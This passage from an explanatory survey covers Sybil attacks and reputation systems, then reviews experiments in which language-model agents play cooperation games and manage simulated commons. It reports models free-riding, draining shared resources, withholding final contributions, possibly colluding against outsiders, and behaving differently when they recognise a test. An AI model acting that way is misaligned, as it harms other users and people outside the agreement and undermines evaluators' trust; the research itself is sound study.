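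If the site keeps the fees, they shut out the poor. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a participant can earn about 10 points over an average stay. A unit of money is worth 1 point to a poor participant but only 0.01 points to a wealthy one. Cheating once gains 1 point, so the fee has to be at least 100 units to deter the wealthy. That fee is worth 100 points to a poor participant, who would earn only about 10 and so will not join. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best fee will often exclude some people and still be too low to deter the richest.

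A fee for each name would also burden an owner whose agent has only one small correction to offer. Owners who reuse a name could spread the fee over many tasks, but someone who needs an agent only once could not. A bond, a deposit that the holder loses for misconduct, would be cheaper for honest visitors who got it back. Friedman and Resnick point out that a bond needs a central authority to judge misconduct, while an entry fee does not.

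### Issuing one name per person

Their second remedy avoids the fee. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one special identifier for a given setting, such as a family of support groups. People may still use ordinary names, but everyone defects against anyone who does. Using the special identifier is in effect a promise not to come back under another name. In equilibrium everyone uses it, and the group can return to the simple rule for permanent names, under which honest newcomers are not penalized.

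This does not require people to reveal who they are. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an analogy. A participant writes a new identifier on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet inside. She can now show other people a certified identifier, and not even the intermediary knows that it belongs to her. In practice, a cryptographic technique called a blind signature replaces the envelope. She should wait a random time before using the identifier, or the intermediary could guess that the newest identifier belongs to the latest applicant.

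Someone has to decide how widely one identifier should apply. If it covers all online auctions, a bad record follows a seller to each of them, but others can also link activities the seller would rather keep separate. The scheme also depends on everyone already having one verified identity to apply with, and a person who can borrow other people's identities can still collect several identifiers. Ford (2007) later proposed "pseudonym parties" to enforce a rule of "one person, one persona" without identifying users.

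Giving each instance of an AI agent its own identifier would achieve nothing, since the owner can start another instance at any time. The intermediary would have to issue the identifier to the owner, or to a lasting agent that the owner could not easily replace.

### One party with many names

Whitewashing replaces one name with another, while in a Sybil attack one party uses many names at the same time. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, which often give the same job to several computers in case some are faulty. This protection fails if those computers are really one computer using several names.

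Without a central authority to certify that each name belongs to a different party, the only direct way to check that two names belong to two parties is to set a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proved that a party with 100 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass such a test as 100 participants. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, it can pass as any number, because it can reuse the same resources for each test.

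Vouching does not solve the problem. If a network accepts any name that ten accepted names vouch for, ten colluding parties can vouch for as many false names as they like. If honest participants don't test names at the same time, even one party with minimal resources can show a different name to each group of ten. In a network with 1,000 honest participants, it could get 100 names accepted. Douceur concluded that only a central authority can rule out the attack, except where all parties have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests across the whole network. He considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems. They are no more realistic for AI agents, whose owners range from individuals to companies with vast computing power.

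*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that using a central authority can also be expensive and slow in a large system, because in practice somebody must check manually or in person that each party receives only one identity.

### Why trust needs a starting point

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that if a network cannot keep false names out, a large class of scoring methods cannot stop those names from influencing the scores. They represented a community as a network in which each name is a point and each link records how much one name trusts another. A reputation measure uses this network to give each name a score. The measure is symmetric if a name's score depends only on the pattern of links, so that swapping the labels on the points only swaps the scores. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, is symmetric in its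 standard form.

No symmetric measure can resist Sybil attacks unless it is trivial, such as one that gives everyone the same score. Suppose a participant with a low score builds a copy of the entire network out of false names, with the same links among them as among the real ones. The copy of the most trusted participant now has the same pattern of links as the original. A symmetric measure has to give both the same score, so the attacker controls a name at the top of the ranking. Loiseau (2016) explains in *Network Economics* that every symmetric ranking remains vulnerable even if an attacker can add only one extra name.

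A measure is not symmetric if it gives particular parties a special role, for example by starting from a few vetted members or from the person asking. The copying attack fails against such measures because an attacker can copy a trusted party's links but cannot make the copy a starting point. The trust lists that some open-source projects keep for contributors have this kind of starting point.

One such measure, max-flow, treats each link as a pipe with a limited capacity and calculates how much trust can flow from the starting point to a given name. Any trust that reaches the false names must pass through the links that honest participants gave the attacker. Adding more false names does not increase the capacity of those links, so the attacker cannot raise its score this way. Loiseau notes that the attacker can still improve its rank by lowering other people's scores. Another method, PathRank,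 prevents the attacker from improving either its score or its rank.

A trusted starting point is not enough protection against fake accounts, however. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) tested EigenTrust, a version of PageRank for file-sharing networks. EigenTrust follows links at random from a set of trusted users and regularly restarts from that set. The more often it visits a user, the higher that user's score. In Traupman's simulations, attackers exchanged praise with their own fake accounts, which kept the random path circling back to them. One fake account measurably raised an attacker's score, and 50 fake accounts more than doubled it.

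Traupman regards EigenTrust as symmetric because everyone uses the same trusted set. It is not symmetric under the definition above, since swapping a trusted user with an untrusted one would change the scores, but it is still vulnerable. When a trusted user turned dishonest and created disposable accounts, those accounts scored nine times as high, on average, as the ones an ordinary attacker created.

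## CoopEval: whether language models cooperate more when there is a future

The players in Friedman and Resnick's model calculate what a good reputation is worth and act accordingly, but language models may not. They might cooperate out of habit when it doesn't benefit them, or defect when cooperating would benefit them more. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tewolde and colleagues presented CoopEval, which compares ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They kept the models and games the same and changed only the rules under which the models interacted.

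### The same games under different rules

CoopEval tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They played the three-player public goods game described earlier, a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma, and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

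The prompts told each model to maximise its own total points. They left out the names of the games and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, so that a model would be less likely to repeat a textbook answer. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all, under six sets of rules:

- The models meet once.
- The same models keep meeting. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another (δ = 0.8), and everyone sees the last three rounds.
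- The models keep playing with the same δ, but they get new partners every round and see those partners' last three rounds.
- The models get new partners and also see how those partners' earlier partners behaved. This helps them tell a player that punished a free-rider from one that cheated a cooperator.
- The models meet once, but each can let a mediator choose for it.
- The models meet once, but they can first agree on a contract that makes payments between them depend on what they do.

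The games have different payoffs, so Tewolde and colleagues convert them to a common scale, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. In the public goods game, players get 1 unit if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone cooperates, so an average payoff of 1.25 would score 0.5.

| Rules | Average over four games | Public goods game alone | Average after selection |
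|---|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Same partners | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| New partners, simple record | 0.32 | 0.17 | – |
| New partners, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.10 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The top row fits the worry about short-lived agents. When there was no later round, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time, but it still kept its unit in about 80 per cent of public goods games.

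Meeting the same partners again raised the average to 0.59. The public goods game, which most resembles a commons, had the lowest score of the four games under this rule. With three players, a contributor that stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts the other contributor.

Incentives alone don't explain why some rules worked better than others. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be sustained with repeated partners, with mediators, with contracts and, if δ is high enough, with a fuller record. The models had particular trouble using records. Under the reputation rules, they expressed uncertainty about what the other players intended in 58 per cent of their explanations. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a history is harder to act on than a contract, and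 that the models had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct. This is discouraging for short-lived agents, because in theory reputation suits players who rarely meet twice.

### When users switch to better-scoring models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users moved to the models that earned most. The six models began with equal shares of the population. In each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more against the current population gained share from those that earned less.

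In single encounters, GPT-4o lost its place because it sometimes cooperated, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repeated partners, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99, so a model that cooperates doesn't have to lose users to one that free-rides. But the simulation only covered selection among six existing models, and further training for profit might produce one that does better by cheating.

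The calculation requires each model's score against every combination of other models. No such score exists under the reputation rules, because a model meets new partners each round, and they may treat it according to how it treated earlier ones. Its score therefore depends on the whole group it played in, so those two rows of the table have no result after selection.

### Longer futures did not bring more cooperation

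In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round. Their results, converted to the same 0-to-1 scale, were:

| δ | Expected further rounds | Same partner | New partners, simple record | New partners, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

With the same partner, a future almost four times as long made little difference to cooperation. With new partners and a simple record, cooperation fell as the future grew longer, the opposite of what theory would suggest. With the fuller record, cooperation was also highest at the lowest δ, but it did not fall steadily as δ rose.

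These figures are weaker evidence against the theory than they look. In this prisoner's dilemma a lone defector gets 3, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, so the grim trigger condition is δ ≥ (3−2)/(3−1) = 0.5. All three values of δ are above 0.5, so a perfectly rational player could cooperate at each of them. The experiment therefore could not show whether the models would respond to a future too short to sustain cooperation.

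The scoring may also explain part of the fall under reputation. The games ran for a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers weighted each round by the chance that a randomly ending game would reach it. In the main experiments, which had 15 rounds, the first round makes up 30 per cent of the score at δ = 0.7 but only 13 per cent at δ = 0.9. If models cooperate more before anyone has a record, a lower δ will produce a higher score even if their behaviour doesn't change.

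Even so, the score in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.10 when models met once and at least 0.77 when they met the same partner repeatedly, however long they could expect to continue. The models responded more to whether the game was repeated than to how long it was expected to last.

### When the end is near

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested models in matches likely to end too soon for cooperation to be rational. They ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played against each other and ten simple programs. They told the models the chance that the match would end after each round. With the payoffs they used, the grim trigger condition is again δ ≥ 0.5.

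| Chance of ending each round | δ | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts, and its cooperation collapsed only where δ was below 0.5. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative. In one explanation, its stated reason for cooperating despite a 75 per cent chance that the match would end was that this might build trust if the match continued. Between phases, the researchers replaced low-scoring players with copies of high-scoring ones. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase of the short-match tournament, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. Each tournament ran only once, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

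Newer models also differ in how they respond to the chance that the game will end. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told models that the game had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of ending after each round. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after every possible outcome of the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 gave similar answers whatever the probability. As the probability rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose to cooperate less often in the first round and after both players had cooperated, while GPT-5 did so less often after it had exploited its partner or both had defected. Tewolde and colleagues cite this study in support of their own finding that δ makes little difference, but its results are more mixed. The highest probability it tested, 50 per cent, only just reaches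 the point where cooperation stops being rational.

*Nicer Than Humans*, a 2024 comparison of three older models with human players, reports that humans cooperate more when they expect a longer game. It also reports that the models rarely defected first.

A known last round is the closest of these tests to an agent about to be shut down. The player remembers everything that has happened, but nobody can punish it afterwards. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten-round games and told them when the games would end. Three models show how widely they differed:

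- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and still did so 57 per cent of the time in the last.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.

Human players typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. Claude's higher rate may mean that it values cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso could not rule out that it doesn't reason backwards from the end. A developer's next model may also behave differently from its last. Across successive Google models, average cooperation rose from 8 to 57 per cent, while among OpenAI's smaller models it fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent.

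Experimenters can also be wrong about what future the models expect. An early version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) wrongly described the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as knowing the latest round at which the game could end. Fully rational players with that knowledge would defect throughout. The prompts had not told the models about any limit, so their 89 to 95 per cent cooperation was consistent with expecting the game to continue.

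### How much the instructions matter

The last round of a long game has the same incentives as a single encounter. CoopEval's newer models nearly always defected in single encounters, but when Pal and colleagues had models play exactly ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout except GPT-5, which defected only in the last round.

The wording of the prompts may account for some of the difference. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt described the points without telling the models to maximise them. When the researchers added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost all the time, even though the game could still continue. Adding that sentence affected these models more than raising the game's chance of ending from 1 to 50 per cent.

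CoopEval gave its models a similar instruction, and they still cooperated with repeated partners. It also told the models that other players would see each action and might respond to it, which may have helped them see why cooperation would benefit them. For short-lived agents in real use, the owner's instructions could therefore matter more than how long the instance lasts.

### A future without a memory

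The single-encounter and repeated games in CoopEval differ in two ways, because repetition gives a model both a future and a record of the past. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, separated these. They told seven open models that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round with the same partners, then varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. The players in each game were copies of one model. In the public goods game, they contributed at these rates:

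| Model | No past rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

With no memory, six of the seven models contributed at most 11 per cent of the time, despite having a long future. This fits the theory, since players who remember nothing can't punish a free-rider. It also means that extending an agent's life would do little for this kind of cooperation if the agent forgot each round once it ended.

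Two rounds of memory made a large difference, but with more memory, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. An early defection leads to retaliation, which stays on the record and seems to justify more retaliation. To test whether the record's length caused the drop, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in a trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the problem was mainly the record's content. CoopEval varied memory only between two and four rounds, too narrow a range to reveal this pattern.

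An agent that starts each session with a brief summary might therefore be a better partner than one that reads the whole log, but it would also be easier to exploit. When Liu and colleagues paired a copy of Llama 4 Scout that saw two rounds with one that saw 80, the copy with the shorter memory kept trying to cooperate, and it cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner.

Training can change how a model uses its memory. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, its contributions rose from 50 per cent to almost 100 per cent, and it also cooperated more in the three games it had not trained on. Since 98 per cent of the training explanations ended in cooperation, Mistral may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

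### Contracts and mediators need no future

CoopEval's best results came from rules that give agents a reason to cooperate within a single encounter. In the public goods game, a player gains 0.5 by keeping its unit instead of contributing it. If a contract makes each free-rider pay 0.3 to each of the other two players, free-riding gains 0.5 but loses 0.6, so contributing is better whatever the others do. This holds even if the players don't remember each other or expect to meet again.

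A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. It announces in advance that it will contribute for everyone if all three players let it decide for them, and that otherwise each player that delegated will keep its unit. If the other two delegate, a player gets 1.5 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

The models designed these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a contract or mediator, all voted for the proposals they approved of, and the winning proposal applied if the players accepted it. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made full contribution at least as good as free-riding for each player, whatever the others did. Mediators scored 0.47 in that game, compared with 0.88 for contracts. Across the games, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to mediators, and a single refusal stops the mediator described above from contributing for anyone.

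Contracts also shifted payoffs between the models. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 units under contracts, less than the 1 unit it would have earned if every model had free-ridden, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

These arrangements would suit agents that last less than an hour, but something that lasts longer has to enforce them. In CoopEval the software collects every payment. Outside it, somebody has to notice that an agent broke its contract and collect from its owner, or take the money from a bond paid in advance. The agreement may also leave out people who benefit from the commons. For example, a contract among three coding agents does not include the people who will read the project's documentation next year. Tewolde warns that agents could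 use such tools to collude at the expense of outsiders.

### The objection to toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped fund CoopEval, also published *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, in which Cecilia Tilli argues that toy games of this kind with current models cannot provide strong evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The games are much simpler than real situations, and models have probably read about them in training. Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour even when the incentives stay the same. A model that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate because it fails to see how it could gain by cheating, which could be falsely reassuring. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

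The evidence above supports much of this, especially the point about wording. Models may not even cooperate more with repeated partners than with changing ones in general. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a group of five models cooperated somewhat less with fixed partners than with shuffled ones, while humans cooperated more with fixed partners. The point about weak pursuit of goals applies less to some newer models. Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in exactly the last round looks strategic, and the most common reason in the CoopEval models' explanations of their decisions was maximising their own payoff.

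One response is to test whether a result holds under changes that shouldn't matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) illustrates this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters keep the payoffs fixed and vary the model's persona, the wording of its instructions and the format of its memory, running 30 simulations of each version.

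Tilli proposes the larger change of studying particular properties of agents instead of whole scenarios. Researchers would find out how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, then measure how strongly a given agent shows it. Several properties on her list are directly relevant to short-lived agents, including how heavily an agent discounts later rewards, whether it assumes its reputation will matter, and whether it helps enforce norms when others break them. Researchers could test each property in many different tasks, some of them hard to recognise as tests.

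Za, Panos and Čuhel also conclude in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that current tests give limited guidance on the risks of deployment. But their experiments, with more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models, show how a controlled game can isolate a cause. Models cooperated just as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when both were equally likely to match their choices. This suggests that they cooperated with copies because their choices were likely to match, rather than because they recognised them.

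Tilli would use games more narrowly. Researchers would first use agents' properties to predict how a group of them will behave, then run a simulation to check the prediction.

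## Simulated fisheries and successive generations of agents

In CoopEval's public goods game, every round starts with the same units, whatever the players did before. A fishery's stock depends on earlier catches, because fish caught this month can't breed for the next. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim to test whether groups of language models can live off such a stock without destroying it. Unlike short-lived agents, GovSim's five agents stayed together throughout, kept fixed names and memories of earlier months, and talked to one another after every harvest.

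### How a lake runs out of fish

The lake in GovSim holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the five agents privately decide how much to catch. They then see what everyone took and discuss it freely. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery is lost for good. A group survives if its stock lasts 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and for a river that factories pollute.

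If the month starts with h tons and the agents catch x tons in total, the next month starts with 2(h−x). The stock therefore holds steady as long as x is no more than h/2. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Suppose each agent takes 11:

| Month | Tons at the start | Total catch | Tons left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
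| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

When each agent takes 11 tons a month instead of 10, they empty the lake in the fourth month. Each ends up with 39 tons, compared with 120 tons if they had all kept to 10.

An agent that will soon be gone still has a reason to take more. When the lake is below its limit, a ton of fish left in the water becomes two tons by the next month, but all five agents can fish for them. With equal shares, the agent that left the ton gets back 0.4 tons. Its share exceeds one ton only after three months, when the ton has grown to eight, and only if the other four agents have also left those fish alone. An agent with less than three months left therefore gets more by catching the ton now.

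The agents in GovSim had a whole year, and most groups still failed. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each setting. These were the only models in their main results with any surviving groups:

| Model | Groups that survived | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
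| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |

All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models would do. But the results show that agents that persist, remember and talk can still ruin a commons.

Many of the failures look like miscalculation. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest on their own, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept their groups going for longer. Talking to each other partly made up for this weakness. When the researchers stopped the four most successful models from talking, overuse rose by about 22 per cent.

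The researchers also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Groups survived four months longer on average. But the sentence gave the sustainable amount, so it may have helped as much by sparing the agents the arithmetic as by making them think about everyone else.

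### An energy reserve and the weight of the future

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and compared them with calculated players that gave more or less weight to the future. In each run, four copies of one model managed electricity for four users. Each user produced some power by day but needed more at night, leaving it 2.75 kilowatt-hours short. An agent could cover the gap by drawing on a shared reserve, switching off some demand or, as a last resort, using the public grid.

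The instructions told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. They warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce its capacity for everyone, but did not ask agents to preserve it. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken, and did not know the run would last 24 rounds.

Like many fish populations, the reserve refills fastest when it is half full. If it holds S and its capacity is K, it gains rS(1−S/K) each day, where r is the refill rate, up to a maximum of rK/4. In the condition with the greatest scarcity, K began at 60 and r was 0.611, so the reserve could replace at most about 9.2 kilowatt-hours a day, while the agents' combined shortfall was 11. To sustain the reserve, each agent had to save a little under half a kilowatt-hour per round.

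All three models preserved the reserve almost perfectly when it could replace everything the agents needed, but drained it when it could not. In 29 of the 30 runs with the greatest scarcity, the reserve became effectively empty, and the agents then had to buy most of their emergency power from the grid.

The researchers measured depletion by how far the reserve was below half full, on average. A score of 0 means it never closed a round below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty. They also calculated what self-interested players would do in the same conditions if they gave different weights to later rounds. With a weight of 0.95, for example, electricity in the next round counts 95 per cent as much as electricity now, and electricity in the round after that counts about 90 per cent as much.

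| | Need 10% above the refill limit | Need 20% above the refill limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated players, weight 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Calculated players, weight 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The study shows what a shorter future would do to rational players, but not how models respond to one, because the agents never saw these weights. A weight can be read as the probability of staying for another round, so 0.95 corresponds to an average stay of 20 rounds and 0.90 to 10. Agents that stayed for all 24 rounds therefore used the reserve much as self-interested players would if they expected to stay for about ten.

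The same figures suggest that even a little turnover might be enough to deplete a commons. A player with a weight of 0.95 would preserve the reserve. But if it has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced after each round and does not care about its successor, its effective weight falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and it will help to drain the reserve.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are impatient, because poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. Longer reasoning helped only one of the three models, Gemini, whose score in the scarcest condition fell from 0.455 to 0.102.

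### Contributing out of habit

A model that contributes its share out of habit does not need a stake in the future to do so. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looks for such habits in a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability p.

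If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1−p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if p is above 0.5. A group that responds to the stakes should contribute nothing when the risk is low and 20 units each when it is high.

Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 paid about 20 units each at every level of risk above zero. Grok 4.20 generally paid far more than its share. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero and there was nothing to prevent. Whether they did so depended partly on the instructions. When the researchers told players that only their own final cash mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk, but still paid about 20 units at a risk of just 10 per cent.

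The same study shows that an agent can make its group fail by withholding its contribution in the final round. Qwen typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. Its groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games, although every group would have succeeded if each player had repeated its ninth-round contribution. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

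Qwen skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed it as when it did not, so it was not carefully calculating when it could safely stop. The effect on the group was the same as if it had been. When a shared project needs every contribution, one player stopping early can waste all the others' contributions. Groups of Claude or Grok players paid more than the minimum, so they could absorb the loss.

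### When groups get larger

GovSim had five agents, while a popular public website may serve thousands. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They told three models to be either selfish or considerate of the group, and asked them to write strategies, first in words and then as code. The code made the decisions, so the researchers could run 20-round games with up to 256 players without querying a model in every round.

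One of their three games resembles a fishery. Each player takes either an equal share of the remaining stock or half that share. The stock grows back completely if everyone takes half a share, but nothing is left if everyone takes a full one. A player who takes half saves 12.5 per cent of the stock in a group of 4, but less than 1 per cent in a group of 64. Players see only how many others held back in the previous round, so they can't single out anyone who took too much.

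Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy one another. After each set of games, a user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if that user's payoff was higher. The table shows the population's total payoff after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0 per cent (the lowest possible) to 100 per cent (the highest possible).

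| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. In groups of 4, some groups happened to contain only considerate players, and in two of the games these groups did so well that others copied them. Every strategy lasted for the whole game and could use its full history, so in this simulation larger groups led to selfish play even without turnover. The players were also anonymous and could not talk or make agreements, though real projects can allow these things.

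Huynh and colleagues found that the outcome of copying also depends on whom players compare themselves with. They kept groups at six players but varied the size of the population they were drawn from. When the population was a single group, copying favoured Qwen, because a player that contributes less than its companions always ends up with more. At 90 per cent risk, groups formed this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models chosen at random. With 30 players in many overlapping groups, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Someone choosing an agent would therefore do better to look at how well projects that use it do than at whether it outperforms other agents on the same project.

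### Agreeing on a rule

The agents in GovSim had to reach agreements through conversation. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) replaced the conversation with a vote. Each round, every agent proposed a rule for the group in ordinary language, they all voted, and the winning rule appeared in everyone's instructions for the next round. Agents could also see how well some of the others were doing, and could punish them at some loss to themselves. Nobody told them how their choices affected the resource, so they had to learn it from experience.

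Each group lasted until the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed. To find out what made groups last, the researchers removed the vote, the information about others' success, or both. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

| What agents had | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Information about others' success only | 17.6 |
| Vote on a shared rule only | 27.1 |

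Seeing who was doing well helped little, perhaps because the most successful agent in a given round may be the one taking too much. The shared rule helped more, but not with every model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models' groups.

Punishment was available in all these versions, so they do not show how much it contributed. The researchers removed it only in simulations with simple programs that followed fixed rules, and cooperation then broke down faster.

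The winning rule is a sentence, so a project could give it to agents that arrive after the vote. But somebody still has to choose a good rule, and the agents in this study had up to 50 rounds to improve theirs.

### The donor game across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a version of Nowak and Sigmund's helping game to test what happens when agents leave and newcomers inherit advice. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair decides how much to give up, and the other receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice. Before deciding, the donor learns what the recipient gave in its previous turn as donor, what the recipient's partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

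After the game, the six agents with the most resources go on to the next generation, and six new agents replace the rest. The new agents receive the survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to adapt this advice into their own strategy. This continues for ten generations. All 12 agents in a run use the same model, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs with each of three models.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more cooperative on average. One of its first-generation agents planned to start by giving 40 per cent of its resources, while one from the tenth generation planned to start with 62 per cent and had detailed rules for treating generous and mean partners differently. GPT-4o became less cooperative in all five runs, and the opening gift fell from 20 to 6 per cent between two sample strategies. Gemini 1.5 Flash became more cooperative in several runs before its cooperation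 collapsed.

Even Claude succeeded in only three runs out of five. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold below which a group is bound to end up defecting. Five runs are too few to establish one, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that newcomers inherit uncooperative behaviour as easily as cooperative behaviour.

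In a second version, donors could give up some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. The effect of this form of punishment depended on the model. Claude groups ended up richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of meetings. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of meetings and made their groups much poorer. GPT-4o agents punished in fewer than 2 per cent, with little effect.

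When donors could see only one step back in the record of past behaviour instead of three, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's disappeared. With one step, as with CoopEval's simpler record, a donor can't tell whether a recipient that gave little was punishing someone.

### What newcomers inherit

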